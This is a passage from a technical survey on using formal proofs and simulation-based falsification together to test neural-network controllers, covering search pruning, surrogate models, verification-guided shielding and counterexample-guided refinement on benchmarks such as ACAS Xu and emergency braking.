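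### How much pruning gains

Suppose that a random run fails with probability $p$, and that a proof covers a fraction $c$ of the starting states, weighted by how often the tester samples them. All the failures then lie in the remaining fraction $1-c$, so a run that starts there fails with probability

$$\frac{p}{1-c}.$$

The table applies this to the ACAS Xu collisions with changing vertical separation, which occurred about once in 21 million simulated encounters. The proved shares are hypothetical.

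| Share proved safe | Gain | Collision frequency in the rest | Chance that 1.5 million runs find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 21 million | 7% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 11 million | 13% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 2.1 million | 50% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 210,000 | 99.9% |

Even after a proof shows that 90% of the starting states are safe, the collision is still rare among the rest. Most of the gain comes from proving the last few percent safe, which is usually hardest because those states lie close to real failures.

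Skipping starts that are proven safe can multiply the hit rate by at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of starts that fail, because a proof can't cover starts that fail. Pruning therefore helps little if failures are common. In the emergency-braking study, more than a third of the cells contained a collision, so even proving all the other cells safe would not triple the hit rate.

Pruning also tightens the bound on failure probability when testing finds no failures. If $N$ random runs from the unproved part contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure probability is about $3(1-c)/N$, where $c$ is the fraction proved safe. With 90% proved safe, 10,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 0.00003 instead of 0.0003.

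Whether a proof reduces total computing time depends on how long a simulation takes. For the collision in the table, a 90% proof avoids about 19 million simulations on average before the first failure. That is about 5 hours of computing if a simulation takes a millisecond, and 220 days if it takes a second. Clavière and colleagues needed 288 core-days to prove 90.3% of a different set of ACAS Xu encounters safe. A proof that needed as much computing would reduce the total here only if a simulation took more than about 1.3 seconds on one core. However, an engineer can reuse a proof in later searches of the same controller.

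These calculations apply to random sampling. A guided search may already avoid most of the proved region, and then it gains less.

### Pruning the branches of a control program

A method by Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, comes close to sound pruning. It tests short control programs written by hand, so the controllers are not learned, but the plant model is a neural network. A program with four branches can take $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of branches in ten steps. RampoNN searches them as follows:

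1. For each branch, compute the smallest and largest command it can issue.
2. Take a partial sequence of branches and use the plant model to bound the robustness of all runs that begin with it.
3. If the lower bound is above zero, discard every sequence that begins this way. If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, extend the sequence by one branch and repeat.
4. Pass the complete sequences that remain undecided to S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for a run with negative robustness.

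The method enlarges the computed set at every step to allow for the plant model's error, up to a chosen limit. The pruning is therefore sound for the real plant if the error never exceeds that limit. Tsujio and colleagues assume such a limit is available and don't derive it.

The paper's networks use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. A polynomial in this form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, which makes it easy to bound. On a car-engine model, the box computed for the largest Bernstein network had 20 times the volume of the box found by sampling, compared with about 18,700 times for a ReLU network of about the same size. The paper's text describes the Bernstein box as 19% too large, but the volumes in its results table give 1,901%.

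Making a plant model more accurate can loosen the bounds computed from it. Raising the polynomial degree from 4 to 8 in a four-layer engine network reduced its mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.0014 but made the computed box more than twice as large. A more accurate model needs a smaller error allowance, but looser bounds leave more sequences undecided.

RampoNN was compared with three other methods on the engine and on a water tank, with up to ten steps and a three-hour time limit. S-TaLiRo, used on its own, ran out of time before it found any failure deep in the tree. So did a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks, because its loose bounds left almost every sequence undecided. Rampo, an earlier tool, searched the whole tree without neural-network bounds but found fewer failures than RampoNN. RampoNN found the most failures and was the only method to find the deep failures of the engine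 controller at ten steps.

The paper reports a speed-up of up to 98.27%, which is a factor of about 58 if the percentage is a reduction in running time. The measured times include the reachability analysis but not the training of the plant model.

RampoNN found failures in the engine benchmark but none in a repaired controller after 17 minutes, even though the paper presents the same four-branch program for both. The two tests may have used different conditions. Otherwise, the second search missed failures, which is possible because S-TaLiRo can't prove that an undecided sequence is safe.

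Reachability analysis can also rule out states that the system never enters. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) join short pieces of trajectory into a failing run and use a computed reachable set to limit where the pieces may lie. This restriction excludes no failures if the set contains every reachable state. They report that the search ran faster and found failures in more benchmarks.

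### Guidance from an abstract model

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) apply the model checker Storm to reinforcement-learning policies, but only to guide the search for failures. They group recorded states into clusters and build a graph of the observed transitions between them. Storm then checks whether the graph satisfies a requirement, such as the policy reaching its goal safely with at least 95% probability.

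A clean result from Storm doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the recordings may lack a dangerous transition. The method therefore continues with simulations. It favours states that are unlike the recorded ones and states with a high estimated risk,

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the safety cost of a step and $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight. A neural network, the risk critic, learns this estimate from data.

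The study tested two navigation tasks and an insulin-dosing task, with 100 simulated episodes per search. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The guided search found 94 in the maze task and 86 in the other navigation task, more than either of two rival searches. On insulin dosing, the rival DRLFuzz found the most violations (100), though they were less varied. The method counts a violation when the risk critic's estimate passes a threshold, so some of these may not be real accidents.

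The guided search found its first violation in a single episode on every task. Because failures were this common, the results don't show how well the method would find rare ones. Le and colleagues timed Storm and the search separately, so the search times don't include verification.

Their results show why a tester shouldn't prune with such a graph. When they added a runtime safeguard to the two navigation policies, Storm found no violations, but the search still found 63 for one policy and 57 for the other. A tester who treated Storm's result as a proof would have missed them all.

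The graph can also raise false alarms. In the maze task, the graph's action matched the policy's in only 51% of clusters, so a path through the graph may not correspond to any real run. Le and colleagues treat a violation in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe, but proving that would require replaying the violation with the policy itself.

They also state a theorem that the method misses a violation with probability at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster already marked as high-risk, which is much of what a tester would want to establish. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of simulations, although a search with few simulations can miss a rare failure.

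By contrast, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds an abstraction that gives sound upper bounds on the probability of failure within $k$ steps. If a tester discards regions with sampling shares $m_i$ and failure bounds $b_i$, the discarded failure probability is at most

$$\sum_i m_i b_i.$$

Even a small bound on the failure probability may be too large when failures are rare. If 90% of the starts are discarded because each has a failure probability of at most one in a million, the search could miss failures with a total probability of up to $9 \times 10^{-7}$, about 19 times the total failure probability in the ACAS Xu example.

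### Searching a learned copy of the system

A verifier can also search a *surrogate*, a learned approximation of the whole system, for candidate failures, which the tester then replays on the original system. A failure confirmed by replay is real however inaccurate the surrogate is, but a proof that the surrogate is safe doesn't justify pruning the search on the original.

Kundu and colleagues tested this approach with neural surrogates on 24 problems and found real failures in 14 of them. They used network verifiers and attack algorithms, which follow gradients towards a failure. The verifier nnenum was usually faster, but it timed out on the hardest navigation problem, where an attack algorithm succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

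A simpler version of their tool did better, solving 23 of the same 24 problems. It also solved 10 of 13 others that the neural version doesn't support. It trains a decision tree to predict robustness from a run's inputs, finds the region with the lowest prediction, and runs random simulations there. This is a heuristic, since the tree may be wrong about the regions the search skips.

On a model of two water tanks, nnenum found failures in 2 to 4 seconds per requirement, and the decision tree took 2 to 7 seconds. The decision tree's times include generating the data and training the tree, but nnenum's exclude 4.3 hours of network training. Kundu and colleagues left out this training time because a tester can reuse the network for new requirements.

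*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) introduces FReaK, which makes the surrogate linear. FReaK describes the state by a longer list of quantities, chosen so that the next value of each is almost a linear function of the current values in the list. For example, if the next values of $x$ and $y$ are $0.9x$ and $0.5y + x^2$, adding $x^2$ to the list makes the system exactly linear, because the next value of $x^2$ is $0.81x^2$. To find a candidate failure, FReaK computes the surrogate's reachable set and combines it with the requirement.

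Most systems have no exact linear description with finitely many variables. If the next state is $0.9x + 0.1x^2$, the next value of $x^2$ involves $x^3$ and $x^4$, and adding those as variables brings in still higher powers. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) reports errors below a few percent in simulations but leaves error bounds to future work. The reachable set computed from such a surrogate may therefore omit states the real system can enter.

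However, FReaK needs few simulations. In the 2024 search competition results that Kundu and colleagues reproduce, it needed 4.5 simulations on average to make the automatic-gearbox car break its 20-second speed limit, while the next best tool needed 30.5. On a harder requirement for a line of cars, FReaK needed about 1,350 simulations, but it was the only tool to succeed in all ten trials.

These counts don't include the computation on the surrogate. In *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) identify the mixed-integer program that constructs the failing run as the bottleneck, because its difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

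In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) keep the surrogate nonlinear. They train a neural network to predict how fast the state changes, using any known equations, and then fit a formula to the network. An optimiser uses the formula to look for an input that violates the requirement. If replaying that input on the original system shows no failure, they add the run to the data and retrain. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than search methods that don't model the dynamics, but this count again includes only runs of the original system. Their optimiser doesn't compute a reachable set, so it can't prove even the surrogate safe.

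A verifier can also narrow the choice of disturbances, as when Marabou chose the pixel noise in the taxiing stress test.

### Deciding when a policy needs a safeguard

A map of proved regions is also useful after testing. A *shield* is a program that checks each action a policy chooses while it runs and replaces any that breaks a rule. Because checking every action is slow, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) switches the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the policy's choice safe.

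The method first divides the possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to estimate which are safe. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that each region estimated to be safe is in fact safe, so the sampling results determine which proofs it attempts. Next, the method merges the remaining unsafe regions, which numbered about 60,000 on average in one task, so that the system can quickly check whether an input lies in one. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

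In that task, called Particle World, a policy steers an agent around obstacles. Five policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Without a shield, they later collided in 0.2 to 0.6% of runs, which is rare enough that 100 trials would usually include no collisions.

| | Shield always on | Shield on only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World: time active | 100% | 29–45% |
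| Particle World: running time compared with no shield | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Robot navigation: time active | 100% | 1–62% |
| Robot navigation: running time compared with no shield | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

These running times don't include the proof, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World on a cluster with 160 processors. An engineer has to run the proof only once for each policy. For robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proof to save time and relied on the sampling, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

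The proofs cover single decisions, so a run can pass through a region of safe decisions and fail later. Entering such a region is therefore not enough reason to stop a simulation. The system can still switch off this shield there, because it looks up the next input at every step and can switch the shield back on.

Later work has mostly relaxed the guarantee. In 2025, Le and colleagues added a safeguard that switches to a fallback policy when the risk critic's estimate is too high. It reduced the violations found by about a third, but there is no proof that the critic detects every danger. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe runtime monitors that cover many steps with high confidence but not certainty. They also note that shields with guarantees have so far worked mainly in small, discrete tasks.

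## Using counterexamples to refine a proof attempt

A verifier can use simulation to improve a failed proof, much as a tester can use a proof to narrow a search. When a proof attempt fails, the verifier extracts one possible violation and simulates it on the model. If the simulation ends in an accident, the controller is unsafe. If it doesn't, the violation was a false alarm, and the verifier can use it to find where the analysis was too coarse.

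### The refinement loop

Software engineers call this procedure counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. An abstraction is a simplified version of a system that groups many states together, as a grid of cells does. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes how a verifier can start with a very coarse abstraction and add detail only when the proof needs it:

1. Try to prove the abstraction safe. If this works, stop, because the abstraction includes everything the model can do.
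2. Otherwise, extract a path through the abstraction that ends in the unsafe set.
3. Replay the path on the model. If the model also reaches the unsafe set, stop and report a real failure.
4. If the model can't follow the path, the path is *spurious*. Refine the abstraction so that the path disappears, and return to step 1.

In the earlier example of a robot on a 4-metre track, the spurious path shows where to refine the grid. The grid analysis found a path from cell B (1–2 metres) to the unsafe cell D (3–4 metres), in which the robot drives forward by 1.2 metres. To reach D this way, the robot would have to start beyond 1.8 metres, but its controller drives forward only from positions below 1.5 metres. Splitting B anywhere between 1.5 and 1.8 metres separates these two sets of positions and removes the spurious path. Splitting it at 1.4 metres would not, because the right-hand piece would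 still contain positions from both sets.

The right refinement depends on why the model can't follow the path.

| Why the path is spurious | Refinement |
|---|---|
| The controller chooses this action only elsewhere in the cell | Split the cell |
| The network chooses this action nowhere in the cell | Tighten the bounds on the network, for example by splitting a neuron's range |
| Each step is possible by itself, but no run takes them in succession | Analyse more steps together |
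| Only the controller with rounded inputs fails | Round less coarsely |

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the same loop for single network decisions. The verifier merges neurons to make a smaller network, built so that a proof about it also holds for the original. If a violation found in the smaller network doesn't occur in the original, the verifier replaces the smaller network with a more detailed one.

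### Halving the rounding steps

Bak and Tran apply the loop to ACAS Xu by changing how coarsely the controller rounds its inputs. If the search finds a collision that does not recur when they replay it on the original networks, they halve one of the three rounding steps (position, speed and heading, in turn) and search again.

Halving the step sizes adds work because it creates more pieces to check. Halving the position step quadruples the number of squares, halving the speed step doubles the number of speed ranges for each of the two aircraft, and halving the heading step doubles the number of headings. Halving all three once multiplies the number of pieces by 32, from 1.3 million to 41 million, and halving them again brings it to 1.3 billion.

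Bak and Tran therefore suggest first refining the pieces that failed at the previous setting. This can uncover a real failure without refining the whole unsafe set, but it does not shorten a proof. Finer rounding changes the controller, so a piece that was safe under the old rounding may not be safe under the new one. By contrast, splitting cells in an ordinary reachability analysis leaves the controller unchanged, so earlier proofs remain valid.

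Their completeness theorem guarantees that the loop ends with either a proof for some rounded controller or a real failure of the original. The main case assumes a ball of starting states, with some positive radius, from which the original controller always issues the same sequence of advisories and always causes a collision. While an advisory is in force the motion is linear, so one matrix takes every start in the ball to its final state:

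$$s_{\text{end}} = A\,s_{\text{start}}, \qquad A = e^{A_{c_n}} \cdots e^{A_{c_2}}\, e^{A_{c_1}}.$$

Each factor of $A$ has an inverse, so $A$ has one too, and it maps the ball to an ellipsoid with positive volume inside the unsafe set. After enough halvings, one of the pieces fits inside this ellipsoid. Tracing that piece back along the same advisories leads into the ball, where every start causes a real collision, so the replay confirms the failure. The argument also depends on the rounded controller issuing the same advisories as the original, which it does at least for runs from the middle of the ball once the rounding is fine enough.

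If the original controller fails only from isolated points, no such ball exists. The theorem still holds, because computers store numbers with finite precision and the halving must eventually reach that precision. Halving that far is infeasible in practice, because it would take about 17 rounds to bring the position step down to the spacing of 32-bit numbers at the edge of the operating range, and those rounds would multiply the number of pieces by about $4 \times 10^{25}$.

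The loop can also end with a correct proof that the rounded controller is safe even though the original is unsafe. Suppose a controller issues a disastrous command only when it measures a distance between 30.1 and 30.2 metres. Rounding distances to the nearest half metre keeps such values from reaching the network, so the rounded controller may be safe. An engineer can then install the rounding step, as with the proof for fast ownships, or keep halving the rounding interval in the hope of finding a real failure, though the theorem gives no point at which to stop searching.

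### Resolving the emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells in their 20 Hz braking study unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them in September 2026 by combining a failure search with several kinds of proof. They treated each cell as follows:

- **Search.** They simulated 5,000 random starts with random latent values and added a targeted search. If a run hit the obstacle, they recomputed it in higher-precision arithmetic. A confirmed collision made the cell falsified, and they analysed it no further.
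- **Forward analysis.** For the remaining cells, they computed bounds on the images, the braking commands and the next states, for up to 238 steps. A cell was safe if the upper bound on speed fell to zero while the lower bound on distance was still positive.
- **Tighter bounds and splitting.** If this failed, they adjusted the linear bounds on the network to make them tighter. They also cut the cell into 4, 16 and then 36 equal parts, and all the parts had to pass. For three cells they used 144 parts.
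- **Symbolic analysis.** They analysed several steps together to preserve the links between them.
- **Backward analysis.** They took the last set from the forward analysis and tried to show that no state in it could lead to a collision in the remaining steps. Akinwande and colleagues had already combined the two directions in FABRIC.

This is a looser version of the refinement loop. The search runs before the proof attempt instead of replaying violations from it, and the splits are even instead of guided by a spurious path.

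The table shows which stage decided each cell. The researchers report that backward analysis decided all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe. Subtracting these from the table leaves the formerly unresolved cells and the stage that decided each one.

| Stage | Grey images, all cells | Grey images, formerly unresolved cells | Colour images, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (unsafe) | 3,464 | 1 (0.03%) | 3,498 |
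| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 2,208 (57.1%) | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 551 (14.2%) | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 3 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 1,105 (28.6%) | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 1,825 |

All but one of the formerly unresolved cells are therefore safe. The earlier study's 5,000 simulations had found no collision in that one cell.

The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, of which about 1,030 went to the formerly unresolved cells. The first 80% of all cells took 160 GPU-hours, just over a minute each, while the last 20% took 880, about 26 minutes each. Cai and colleagues reported 374 GPU-hours for their analysis but did not specify the hardware.

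Many of the safe cells could be proved safe without analyzing the camera or the network. The drag figure given earlier implies that the car stops in time without braking from about 3,775 cells. Backward analysis decided 3,774, so these are almost certainly the same cells. The proof was harder for the other 2,762 safe cells, where safety depends on when the car brakes.

The proof for grey images covers little variation in the scene. The generator's four latent variables range only from −0.01 to 0.01, so its images for a given distance probably differ very little. Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that their bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

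### The colour version

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their stochastic world model as the surrogate because the earlier colour generator made the problem too large for the GPU's memory. They resolved 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so these are unfinished rather than failed proofs. They estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

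The 82% includes many easy cells. The car obeys the same equations, so about 3,775 cells are again safe without any braking, and simulation alone showed that 3,498 were unsafe. That leaves about 2,730 cells in which a proof has to take the images into account. The procedure had proved about 900 of these safe, or about a third.

The colour result also applies to a different perception network from the one in the original benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original network, whose attention layers are hard to bound, with a convolutional one. They then compared three networks, giving each the same starting block of 100 cells and 10 GPU-hours.

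| Perception network | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was by far the slowest to verify. Choosing the convolutional network to make the proof easier would more than double the distance error.

### Why one failure makes a whole cell unsafe

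Akinwande and colleagues mark a whole cell unsafe after a single confirmed failure, so a falsified cell may still contain many safe starting states. A cell can be verified only if every starting state in it is safe, which keeps unsafe states out of the verified region.

The reported unsafe area, 34.6% of the state space in the grey version, is therefore an upper limit. If starting faster or closer to the obstacle is always more dangerous, a single boundary separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, and it can cross at most 199 cells of a 100-by-100 grid, so the truly unsafe share would be at least 32.7%. Halving the width and height of the cells would roughly halve the overstatement, because the boundary would cross about twice as many cells, each a quarter of the size.

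### Refining only where the proof fails

A loose bound is good enough if it stays clear of the unsafe set. CARV, the method in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024), uses this to save computation. It computes a quick-to-compute box for each step until one touches the unsafe set. It then recomputes that box from an earlier one, analysing all the steps between them together. If the box still touches the unsafe set, CARV goes further back, up to a chosen maximum number of steps. As a last resort, it recomputes the whole sequence from the start in jumps of that maximum length.

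CARV proved safety in 9.3 seconds for a wheeled robot that has to pass two round obstacles within 52 steps. Splitting the starting set evenly required 648 pieces, 540 seconds and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Another method, which analysed several steps together on a fixed schedule, took 9.7 seconds and failed to prove safety.

In CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues estimate the benefit of each split by calculating how sensitive the final bound is to each state variable and neuron at each step, then split the one with the largest effect. They tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of twelve instances from the 2025 ARCH competition. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and CORA proved five. Neither tool solved the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft.

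Sampled runs violated the other four specifications. Three of these are for the single pendulum and the cart with a rotating weight, which CORA proved safe in continuous time in the 2026 competition. The change to discrete time probably caused these failures, and refining the bounds could not remove them.

### Changing the controller instead of the proof

An engineer can also use a violation to change the controller. König and colleagues retrain their decision trees from the states that led to an alarm. By the time a violation occurs, it is too late to correct the policy's mistake, so they trace the violating set back 10 steps for CartPole and up to 200 for the mountain car. Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions, and the rest start normally to preserve what the policy has learned. They then verify the new tree and repeat the process.

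Retraining with counterexamples raised the average number of verified steps for CartPole from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Two rounds achieved as much as ten rounds without counterexamples. For the mountain car, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof for all 200 steps. Most of the first CartPole alarms examined were false, so some of the CartPole gain may come from trees that are easier to verify rather than safer.

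Kresse and colleagues point out that retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. Their procedure, ReachECO, changes the controller's action only in selected grid cells. At the step where the proof fails, it looks for another action that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. For example, a car that is already too close to stop has to brake earlier, so the repair belongs in a cell the car passed through before.

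Changing a cell's action affects every run through that cell, and two failures may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO therefore looks for one set of changes that satisfies all the repairs found so far, then resumes the proof from the earliest step that the changes affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates. If it tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever the verifier's bounds can prove one safe. If the bounds are loose, it may miss a repair that would work in practice. Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and a car.

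### Where refinement stalls

Refinement takes longer the closer a safe system comes to the unsafe set. The earlier controller halves the state, so from starts between −1 and 1 the next state never exceeds 0.5. An analysis that cuts the starting range into $N$ pieces gives an upper bound of $0.5 + 1/N$. If states above 0.51 are unsafe, the proof needs 100 pieces. If states above 0.501 are unsafe, it needs 1,000. If every state above 0.5 is unsafe, the system is still safe, but no number of pieces can prove it, and refinement continues forever because each round produces another spurious violation just above 0.5.

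Refining by splitting also leads to the exponential growth described earlier. Choosing splits by how much they help reduces the number of pieces, but CLIPPER still could not solve the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables.

Disturbances that can change at every step make it harder to analyse several steps together. In the braking model, each step adds four new latent inputs, so a three-step analysis has 12 latent inputs and two state variables. Cutting each of the 14 inputs in half produces 16,384 pieces. If the latent values stayed fixed throughout a run, there would be only six inputs and 64 pieces. But the verifier would then have to carry the same latent values from one block of steps to the next, for example by adding them to the grid as state variables that never change.

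Refinement also can't remove a violation that depends on an unrealistic sequence of disturbances, such as the sun's sudden jumps in the braking model. The violation passes the replay test, so the loop reports it as a real failure and stops.
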